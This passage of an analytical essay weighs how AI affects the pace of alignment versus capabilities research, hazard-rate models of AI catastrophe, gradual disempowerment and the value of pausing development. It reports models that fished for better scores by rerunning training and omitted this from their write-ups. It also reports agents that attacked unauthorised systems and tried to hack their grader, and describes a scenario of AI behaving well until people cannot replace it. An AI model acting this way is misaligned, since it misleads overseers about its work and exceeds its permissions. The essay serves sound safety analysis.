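In the clearest experiment on alignment research, Anthropic had nine agents improve methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Alignment researchers study this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between how well the strong model performs with weak supervision and how well it could perform if it learned from correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same experiment under the name Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher.

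The people closed about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour of work, assuming that each worked a normal week, while the agents closed about 0.12. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. But it suggests that the agents won mainly by doing ten times as many hours of work in less calendar time. This is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment work that many agents can do at once.

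The experiment is less informative about serial work. The agents had a fixed goal and an automatic score, so they could try many variations and keep whatever worked. They did not have to decide whether weak supervision was the right problem to study. The score was also available only because the researchers had the correct answers. In the situation the experiment is meant to imitate, people would supervise an AI on questions they could not answer themselves.

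OpenAI's records contain no comparable contest, but they do cover its safety work. Researchers on safety monitoring and on the later stages of training credited people with all the ideas they named for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference from pretraining may be temporary, and it comes from interviews with only a few teams. But the interviews do not suggest that AI began supplying ideas for safety sooner than for capabilities.

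The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment also rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other work. If extra time has the same diminishing returns as extra researchers, and λ is between 0.1 and 0.6, that increase would make the research 6–41% faster.

### Checking as the new serial step

Lean can check a proof of VP ≠ VNP without anyone having to trust the model that wrote it. People need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but a computer can check the rest. Checking is therefore unlikely to slow this kind of mathematics much, however quickly AI produces proofs.

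An alignment result is often harder to check. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes models honest even when nobody is watching. Researchers would have to decide whether the agent's tests measured honesty, whether the models could tell they were being tested, and whether the result would hold for a more capable system. A formal proof might settle part of the question, but people would still need to judge whether its assumptions were true of a real model.

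They would also have to check that the agent had described its own work fairly. In Epoch's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which makes the research less useful.

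The problem is not universal. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and their agents dropped exciting claims when the evidence went against them. But even honest work can need a lot of checking. OpenAI's researchers found that work that seemed finished could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

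AI could take over some of the checking too. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. However, it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Because both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

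AI reviewers are hard to evaluate on new questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on testing research agents, points out that most benchmarks grade an agent against existing human work, such as a published result. Without that comparison, a reviewer has to judge the research directly, and a paper can look sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described.

A further difficulty for alignment is that an automated reviewer could itself be misaligned and approve a flawed method for training its successors. People would then need some way to check the reviewer before relying on it to save time. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and puts great hope in automated ones, but he singles out making them safe as especially worth serious effort.

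Human checking can greatly limit how much AI speeds up a project, even if it is a small part of the work today. Suppose an alignment project takes ten months of research and two months of checking by people. If AI makes the research a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about 2.1 months, which is less than six times as fast as before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a world in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

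Companies can hire more people to check separate results at the same time, but that does not help when one result determines what researchers should try next. If an alignment solution required 20 such results in sequence and each took two months to check, checking alone would take more than three years. That is much shorter than Soares's 25 years, but it could still be too long if capabilities were advancing quickly.

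### Which field gains more

The same AI labour can also work on capabilities. In the earlier example, alignment would be ready in 10 years and the danger date was 9.1 years away. If AI made capabilities research 1.7 times as fast, as METR's estimate suggests, the danger date would be only 5.3 years away. Under the ratio condition, alignment research would then have to become almost 1.9 times as fast for alignment to be ready in time.

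Capabilities research will probably gain more from AI agents than alignment research will, because much of it has a clear score, such as how quickly a model runs or how many programming problems it solves, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep the best. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written by some of the researchers behind the two-paper experiment, notes that companies have already used agents productively to make AI systems more efficient. The article says this kind of work is unlikely to produce explosive progress by itself. But slower progress on open-ended questions would also hold back alignment, probably more than it would hold back capabilities.

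Consider a capabilities project that needs only a week of human checking but otherwise matches the alignment project above. The same hundredfold gain in research speed would make it more than 30 times as fast, while the alignment project would become less than six times as fast. Alignment's speed relative to capabilities would fall to less than a fifth of what it was.

Capabilities researchers also have to wait for training runs, chips and data centres. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Theoretical alignment work needs much less hardware. If Yudkowsky is right that the main problem is mathematical, AI could help alignment more than capabilities, as long as researchers can state the problem precisely enough for a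 computer to check the answer.

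## Gradual-harm models

In a gradual-harm model, alignment research has no deadline, so its speed matters less than it would with one. Harm, or the risk of it, builds up over time or with each gain in capability, so the total is what matters. Some of this harm is actual loss, such as money stolen with the help of AI. In other cases, nothing may go wrong for years, but a catastrophe could happen at any time.

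### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. H is then 0.12 and the probability is about 11%, slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened by then.

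The chance of survival is e^(−H), so cutting H by 0.1 multiplies that chance by about 1.1. This raises survival from 82% to 90% if H was 0.2, but only from 5% to 5.5% if H was 3. A given cut in H therefore adds the most percentage points when the other dangers are small, whereas in the deadline model a year of delay helps most when the race is close.

### State and step hazard

Gan uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard builds up for as long as a system of a given capability exists. For example, a deployed model may act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, no matter how fast developers make the advance.

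Suppose developers will take AI through four new levels of capability. Each step up adds 0.05 to H, and each year spent at a level adds 0.02. If they spend one year at each level, the steps add 0.20 and the years add 0.08, so H is 0.28 and the risk is 24%. If they spend two years at each level, the steps still add 0.20 but the years add 0.16, so H is 0.36 and the risk is 30%. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard only until development resumes and the same steps are taken, and state hazard continues throughout.

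Delay can still reduce the total if researchers use the time well. In the example, if researchers learned enough in the extra years to cut every hazard by a third, the risk at the slower pace would be 21%, lower than at the faster pace.

Learning does not always make delay worthwhile, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a case in which state hazard is the same at every level, there is no step hazard, safety knowledge grows steadily with time, and the danger ends when development reaches its final level. A slow developer goes through the same months of hazard as a fast one, plus extra months. The extra months are the safest because knowledge has grown, but they still add some hazard. Delay can reduce risk in this model only if a greater hazard than the present one lies ahead, so that the new knowledge has more to protect against.

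### What builds up

Hazard rates describe how risk adds up without explaining where it comes from. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an influential explanation in two parts, and the first part involves no decisive moment. Machine learning is very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly. For example, an AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn in the same way how to help him decide whether he should.

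As institutions hand more work to AI, Christiano expects them to pursue whatever they can measure. Police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. At first people will notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system will be too complex for them to repair without more AI, which will also be pursuing some measurable goal. Processes that nobody would have chosen will gradually gain power. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a while.

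In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they will have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs will be able to stop them from taking it back. The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first part of Christiano's story is likely enough to worry about, although its author does not consider the objections decisive. The story depends on people repairing their measures too slowly, and Christiano does not estimate when they would fall behind.

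*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) focuses more on institutions than on what developers train AI to do. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. If AI did all this work, these institutions would no longer need people. The paper compares the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

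In these models, humans gradually lose influence. In the milder version, people stay rich or become richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Some remedies would only create a similar problem elsewhere. If the state redistributed the profits of AI, for example, people would keep an income but would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

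Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but think people can still prevent it. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignore them will gain an advantage. The process need not take very long. They quote Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. He thinks the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

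*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Society may partly recover from individual disruptions, but it becomes more fragile overall. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040, after years of AI-generated propaganda, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust obstructs the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

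Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world recovered from the pandemic. Kulveit and colleagues have a better argument for irreversibility, because in their account the people who would have to reverse the process are the ones losing power.

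### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition and feedback always makes things worse. He expects people to respond to what they think AI will do, sometimes long before it happens, much as customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They might organise against AI, or different countries might adopt it at very different speeds. The path could then branch, reverse or change suddenly. He uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

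The criticism is only partly fair. Kasirzadeh does include resistance to surveillance, though in her account this resistance leads governments to watch people more closely. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons to expect resistance to fail. People who refuse to use AI lose out to those who use it, and an automated security service could stop protests before they grew. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks a country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

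The disagreement is therefore about whether opposition would work, and nobody has good evidence either way. Jedlička is right that opposition makes a smooth decline harder to predict. But he also thinks major social conflict is a real possibility, so his alternative is not necessarily safer.

### Harm that stays bounded

If opposition does work, gradual harm may level off without ending in catastrophe. Suppose criminals use AI to steal $10 billion a year. That is a serious loss, but people can measure it, weigh it against the benefits of AI and reduce it the next year with better defences. A method that prevents a fifth of these losses saves $2 billion a year once it is in use, even if it arrives late.

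The milder form of disempowerment is a borderline case. Living standards might never fall below today's, but Kulveit and colleagues still count this outcome as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the economy towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about how well people live might reasonably call the harm bounded.

Humanity's long-run chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends on whether the cumulative hazard, H, grows without limit. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives humanity a 37% chance of surviving for a century but less than a 1% chance of surviving for five centuries. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, H levels off at about 0.72, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 49%.

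A ceiling on the hazard rate does not have the same effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which the hazard rises with consumption towards a fixed maximum. Even if that maximum were 0.5% a year, every 200 years spent near it would add about 1 to H, which corresponds to a 63% chance of catastrophe over that period.

### Faster growth and existential risk

Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to keep falling. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can help it fall, even if that progress makes the next few decades more dangerous.

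They begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The risk that society runs at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and v(A) is the speed at which society passes through that level, then

H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

Doubling the speed halves H. Society reaches the dangerous levels sooner, which may raise the hazard per year for a while, but also leaves them sooner. If progress stopped, the hazard rate would never change and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to the technology of 1924. The danger per year might be much lower, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

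The effect can be small. In one illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The simple model gives no reason why later technology should be safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate may then rise before it falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists also use the name Kuznets curve for pollution that gets worse and then better as a country grows richer. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version by Aschenbrenner made consumption the source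 of the risk, when technology is the more plausible source. In the 2024 model, new technology raises the hazard directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers his objection.

Their result depends on everything that affects the hazard rate speeding up together. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is the danger of current technology multiplied by a safety factor. The safety factor falls with calendar time t, as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. If the danger grows as (1 + t)^0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If faster progress makes the danger grow as (1 + t)^1.5, H grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

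AI could easily be such a case. If growth speeds up capabilities research but regulators and alignment theorists still need the same number of years, the acceleration is not balanced. The result therefore supports speeding up technology as a whole much more strongly than speeding up AI alone.

The risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from inventing it. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's early draft imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years and expected the hazard rate to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. The same reader expected a sudden leap to the end of growth to be very risky. Both expectations assume step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this case by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. With the same precautions,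 doubling the speed multiplies H by 2^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Effect on H of doubling the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard only) | Halves |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 (step hazard only) | No change |
| 2 | Doubles |

With ζ = 1, progress is like Russian roulette. Each new technology is one pull of the trigger, and the time between pulls does not affect the total risk. A value above 1 would make sense if people needed time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

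Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make faster growth safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because people take more precautions when more is happening at once. This depends partly on having precautions that each cover many experiments, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than ones that must be bought for every laboratory, such as protective equipment. They also assume that policy is optimal, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that real policy on existential risk is far from optimal.

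In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A simple example shows how growth above a certain rate can still increase risk. Suppose society passes v levels of technology a year, and each level adds 0.04/v of state hazard and 0.01 × v of step hazard. The total hazard per level is 0.05 at one level a year, falls to 0.04 at two levels a year, and rises back to 0.05 at four.

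Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about slowing technology in general, and they write that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, therefore goes too far in concluding that their paper demolished the case for technological pauses.

Whether stagnation is safer also depends on how far ahead people look. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Suppose today's hazard is 0.01% a year, while getting past the peak would quickly add 2 to H and then end the danger. Humanity would have a 14% chance of surviving the peak, but a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years of stagnation. Stagnation would become the riskier choice only after 20,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about the very long run,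 but someone mainly concerned about the next few centuries could accept their mathematics and still prefer stagnation.

### Why partial progress counts

In a gradual-harm model, alignment research is useful even if nobody finishes solving alignment. In Gan's version, safety knowledge, S, multiplies the hazard at every later moment by e^(−S), so each addition to S lowers all later hazard, and there is no threshold that researchers must reach first.

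Suppose the cumulative future hazard, H, is 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of survival. A new method that cuts every later hazard rate by 10% lowers H to 0.45 and raises the chance of survival to 64%. A second method that makes another 10% cut raises it to 67%. If the first method arrives alone and only after half the hazard has passed, H falls to 0.475 and the chance of survival, measured from the start, is 62% rather than 64%. The delay therefore loses about half the method's benefit. In a deadline model, a late method would lose all of its benefit, and one method without the other might be worth nothing.

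Relative speed is a poor measure of risk in gradual-harm models. Doubling the speed of both alignment and capabilities research leaves relative speed unchanged, but it halves the time society spends at each level of capability and so halves state hazard. If capabilities research stops while alignment research continues, relative speed becomes infinite, but existing systems still add some hazard every year.

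Alignment knowledge lowers later harm only if it still works on later systems and addresses the cause of the harm. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. An AI lobbyist could do exactly what its employer wanted and still help shift power away from most people. Absolute progress would still help against that danger, but much of it would have to be in politics and economics.

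### One funding cut in three models

Suppose a recession cuts research budgets and halves the speed of all divisible work in both fields. At full speed, capabilities research needs 20 years and alignment needs 24. After the cuts, capabilities research takes 40 years. The table shows what the cuts do in two deadline models and one gradual-harm model.

| Model | Without the cuts | With the cuts |
|---|---|---|
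| Deadline; all alignment work is divisible | Alignment takes 24 years and capabilities 20, so alignment is late | Alignment takes 48 years and capabilities 40, so alignment is late |
| Deadline; 10 of alignment's 24 years are a serial floor | Alignment takes 24 years and capabilities 20, so alignment is late | Alignment takes 38 years and capabilities 40, so alignment is in time |
| State hazard of 1% a year until capabilities research is complete | 18% risk of catastrophe | 33% risk of catastrophe |

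If all the work is divisible, the cuts postpone the catastrophe by 20 years but do not prevent it. If alignment has a serial floor of ten years, the cuts slow only the other 14 years of its work, and they prevent the catastrophe. Any floor over eight years would be enough. If capabilities research also had a floor, alignment's floor would have to be more than eight years longer than that one.

In the last row, the danger comes from existing systems, and the stronger AI that developers eventually build ends it. The cuts double the wait for that AI, so they nearly double the risk. If safety knowledge gradually reduced the hazard to 37% of its starting level by the time capabilities research was complete, the cuts would still raise the risk, from 12% to 22%, because they would slow the learning as well. If the danger were all step hazard, the cuts would not change the risk.

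The same recession can therefore make no difference, avert disaster or be a serious setback, depending on the model. Estimates of how fast each field is moving cannot settle which, because the models all use the same speeds. They differ in whether alignment work can be divided and whether stronger AI creates the danger or removes it.

### When gradual harm leads to a threshold

Some of the best-known accounts fit neither type of model. The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well while people can still replace them, because that is the best way to gain more of it. People come to depend on automation until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point the systems have no reason to keep behaving well. Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.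 He adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a weakening of society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's cyberattack scenario fits the same pattern.

A hazard rate can describe this kind of risk even though the collapse itself is sudden. Suppose a major shock hits the world once a decade on average. At first society can survive any shock, but the chance that a shock is fatal rises by one percentage point a year. Over 30 years the cumulative hazard H reaches 0.45, which is a 36% risk of collapse. Partial protection helps a great deal, since safeguards that halve the rate at which society weakens cut the risk to 20%. Nobody could predict the danger date because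 it depends on when a shock arrives.

A slow decline can also have a deadline. Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence over institutions every year, and can reverse the trend only while they still have at least half of what they have today. They have about 23 years to act. A law that reduces the loss to 2% a year gives them about 34, but it only postpones the same outcome unless people use the extra 11 years to build something more lasting. This is why a stopgap can be worth having in Kulveit and colleagues' account. The work that has to meet the deadline is largely political, since it consists of keeping people able to change course.

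Society could also face both dangers at once, if existing AI carries a state hazard while alignment must be ready before stronger AI arrives. Suppose the earlier forecaster expects alignment to be two years late, with a standard deviation of five years, and the danger date is ten years away. With a state hazard of 1% a year until then, the chance of getting through both dangers is 31%. Delaying capabilities by a year raises it to 38%, and would help unless the state hazard were above about 20% a year. If she instead expected alignment to be ten years early, a state hazard of just over 0.9% a year would make the same delay harmful.

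## How much a month of delay is worth

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He still considered a complete stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

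The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this would take much longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks are needed, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

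Both men could be right about what a year would achieve, because "greatly reduce" and "very small" are different targets. A year that cut the risk from 75% to 40% would reduce it greatly but still leave it enormous. These percentages come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan has built a model around them that assigns a value to each month of delay.

### The first month

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard, H, of 1.386.

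Suppose developers stop improving capabilities for a month but continue their safety research at the usual rate. They then follow the same path as before, one month late. The pause changes H in two ways:

- Researchers gain some safety knowledge, m, which lowers all later hazard by about that fraction. If A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, this saves about m × A.
- The AI that already exists stays in use for an extra month, which adds its monthly hazard, w.

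The value of the month is therefore mA − w. At the beginning of takeoff, a month of research adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, all of the 1.386 is still ahead, and standing still adds only 0.002. The first month is worth

0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117,

which lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%.

A 12-month pause is worth about seven and a half times as much as its first month, rather than 12 times, because each month's knowledge reduces a hazard that earlier months have already reduced. The full pause lowers H by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, leaving a 40% risk. The table extends the calculation to other pauses at the start of takeoff, assuming that research stays equally productive and that developers add no computing power during the pause.

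| Length of pause | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% |
| 12 months | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% |
| 3 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 3% |

On these assumptions, a two-year pause would cut the risk by about three-quarters, which fits Amodei's first essay, but getting it down to 3% would take five years. No pause could bring the risk below 2.7%, because existing AI adds a little hazard during the pause. The table seems to support Lifland as well, but it is not independent evidence, since the model's main inputs come from his organisation.

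### Judgments, not estimates

The 18-month, 75% and 40% figures first appeared in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gave them only "for the sake of example". The group called itself "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty". In the example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group thought such a system could achieve a risk of 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

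Gan represented this system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, which is a large simplification. He then set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would lower the risk to 40%. Because the 40% was an input to the model, citing it as proof that a year's pause nearly halves the risk would be circular. Gan says that his numbers are not estimates and that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

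The result depends heavily on the inputs. If safety research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, a 12-month pause would lower it to about 57%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the original pause would lower it to 10%, a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 35. Gan notes that many people would start from a lower figure. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and median answers in surveys of AI researchers range from 5% to 10%.

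A commenter on Soares's 2022 note about serial work put a much smaller value on time. The commenter thought the key interval was between people understanding the basic shape of a future AGI and that AGI becoming strongly superintelligent, and felt that each doubling of this interval could be worth about 0.5–1% of the future. On this view, going from one year to two helps as much as going from five to ten, so extra months are worth most when the interval is short.

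The commenter's interval is close enough to Gan's takeoff period for a rough comparison, though the two differ. Lengthening it from 18 months to 30 is about three-quarters of a doubling, which the commenter would value at 0.4–0.7% of the future. In Gan's model, the same delay lowers the risk by 35 percentage points, at least 50 times as much. Neither figure is based on measurement. If people build superintelligence before they understand it, the commenter's interval would be negative, and doubling it would make things worse.

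### Why late months can do harm

Gan's model is more useful for seeing how the value of a month's delay changes during takeoff. The table shows the formula's results at four dates on the full-speed path.

| Month when the pause begins | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (mA) | Added by standing still (w) | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
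| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a month's delay reaches zero at month 15.9, when the learning saves about 0.08 and the pause itself adds about 0.08. Two-thirds of the total hazard is still ahead, so a month of learning saves two-thirds as much as it did at the start. The larger change is in w, which has grown more than thirtyfold. Developers who pause after month 15.9 keep a very capable and poorly understood AI in use for another month, and in this model continuing would be safer.

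How developers use their computing power during the pause affects when pausing stops helping. If they move it from capabilities research to safety research, they learn about twice as fast as usual, the first month is worth 0.255, and pausing helps until month 16.7. If they use it all to serve customers, they learn half as fast as usual and pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

The negative values also depend on the danger ending with the takeoff period, perhaps because an AI that people still control can help align its successors. This assumption is hard to defend for someone who expects superintelligence soon after the takeoff period and considers it the greatest danger. If the danger continued afterwards, more of it would remain at every date, and late months would be worth more.

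### What Gan means by a deadline

The "deadline" in Gan's title is the longest delay a regulator can allow before a rival might catch up, not the danger date. Gan sets it at 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. The project puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms.

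Missing Gan's deadline means a rival may take the lead, while missing the danger date in the deadline model means catastrophe. A pause that moves the danger date back gives alignment more time, but it uses up some of the 12 months Gan's deadline allows.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise to meet this deadline and also keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling. He sets the ceiling at 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month for each. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the AI at the end of takeoff would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take about three months, for a total of 17.2 of the 30 months available (the original 18 plus 12 of delay). If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy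 could meet both the deadline and the ceiling.

The most protective policy he describes begins with a year in which all computing power goes to safety research. Developers then follow the original path, one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. This leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity of safety research. The policy still works if that productivity is as low as 69% of the assumed value, although the risk is then 8%. Customers would receive no service for 30 months, so it is hard to imagine any company accepting the policy.

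How much a 12-month delay reduces risk depends on how much extra computing power safety researchers are ready to use. The remaining risk is 40% if safety research continues at its usual rate, 15% if it gets the computing power freed up from capabilities research during the pause, and 2% if all spare computing power goes to safety until the end of takeoff.

### Whose risk of waiting?

Gan's comparison between learning and exposure has a precedent in a 2021 model by Damon Binder, summarised in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). In Binder's model, launching a superintelligent system carries a one-off risk of catastrophe. Waiting lets researchers reduce that risk but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war, that an aligned superintelligence could prevent. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is improving at a yearly rate equal to the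 yearly risk from those other dangers.

Suppose the risk of extinction from launching is 20% now and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. Under Binder's rule, the wait should be about 29 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1%. If other dangers carried a 1% risk per year, the wait would be about eight years and the acceptable risk from launching about 9%. A government that feared for its own survival might use the 1% figure and launch long before it was in humanity's interest.

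Bostrom's model has the same structure, but he measures outcomes by how long people alive today can expect to live. This person-affecting standpoint leaves out the value of future generations, so extinction counts only as the deaths of the people it kills. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that an aligned superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. Launching immediately would then be better than never launching unless the risk of killing everyone were above 97%.

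The best delay in his simplest model, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(d₀ + r)/(d₀ − d₁)],

where p is the risk from launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The death rates before and after a successful launch are d₀ (1/40 a year) and d₁ (1/1,400 a year). If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the starting risk is again 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Under Binder's rule, the delay lasts until the risk is below 1%. Safety improves at the same rate in both models, but they include different harms from waiting. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, which he assumes amount to about 2.5% of people a year, while Binder counts only dangers to humanity's survival.

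Faster safety progress does not always justify a longer wait. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately, because waiting lowers the risk so little. At 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90% a year, it is less than two, because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

Bostrom does not claim that his standpoint is the only reasonable one. He leaves the interests of future generations to later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be justified if future lives count and the delay lowers existential risk. Even people who care mainly about the present population may want humanity to outlive them, and counting life-years leaves out that wish. The short delays he arrives at are therefore poor evidence against Lifland, who wants to prevent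 the loss of humanity's whole future. But they show that two people can agree on every fact about AI safety and still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

### Pausing early or late

A delay may be worth more if researchers have an advanced system to study. In his first essay, Amodei said that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. He describes one failure that researchers could study, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems it had no instructions to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work.

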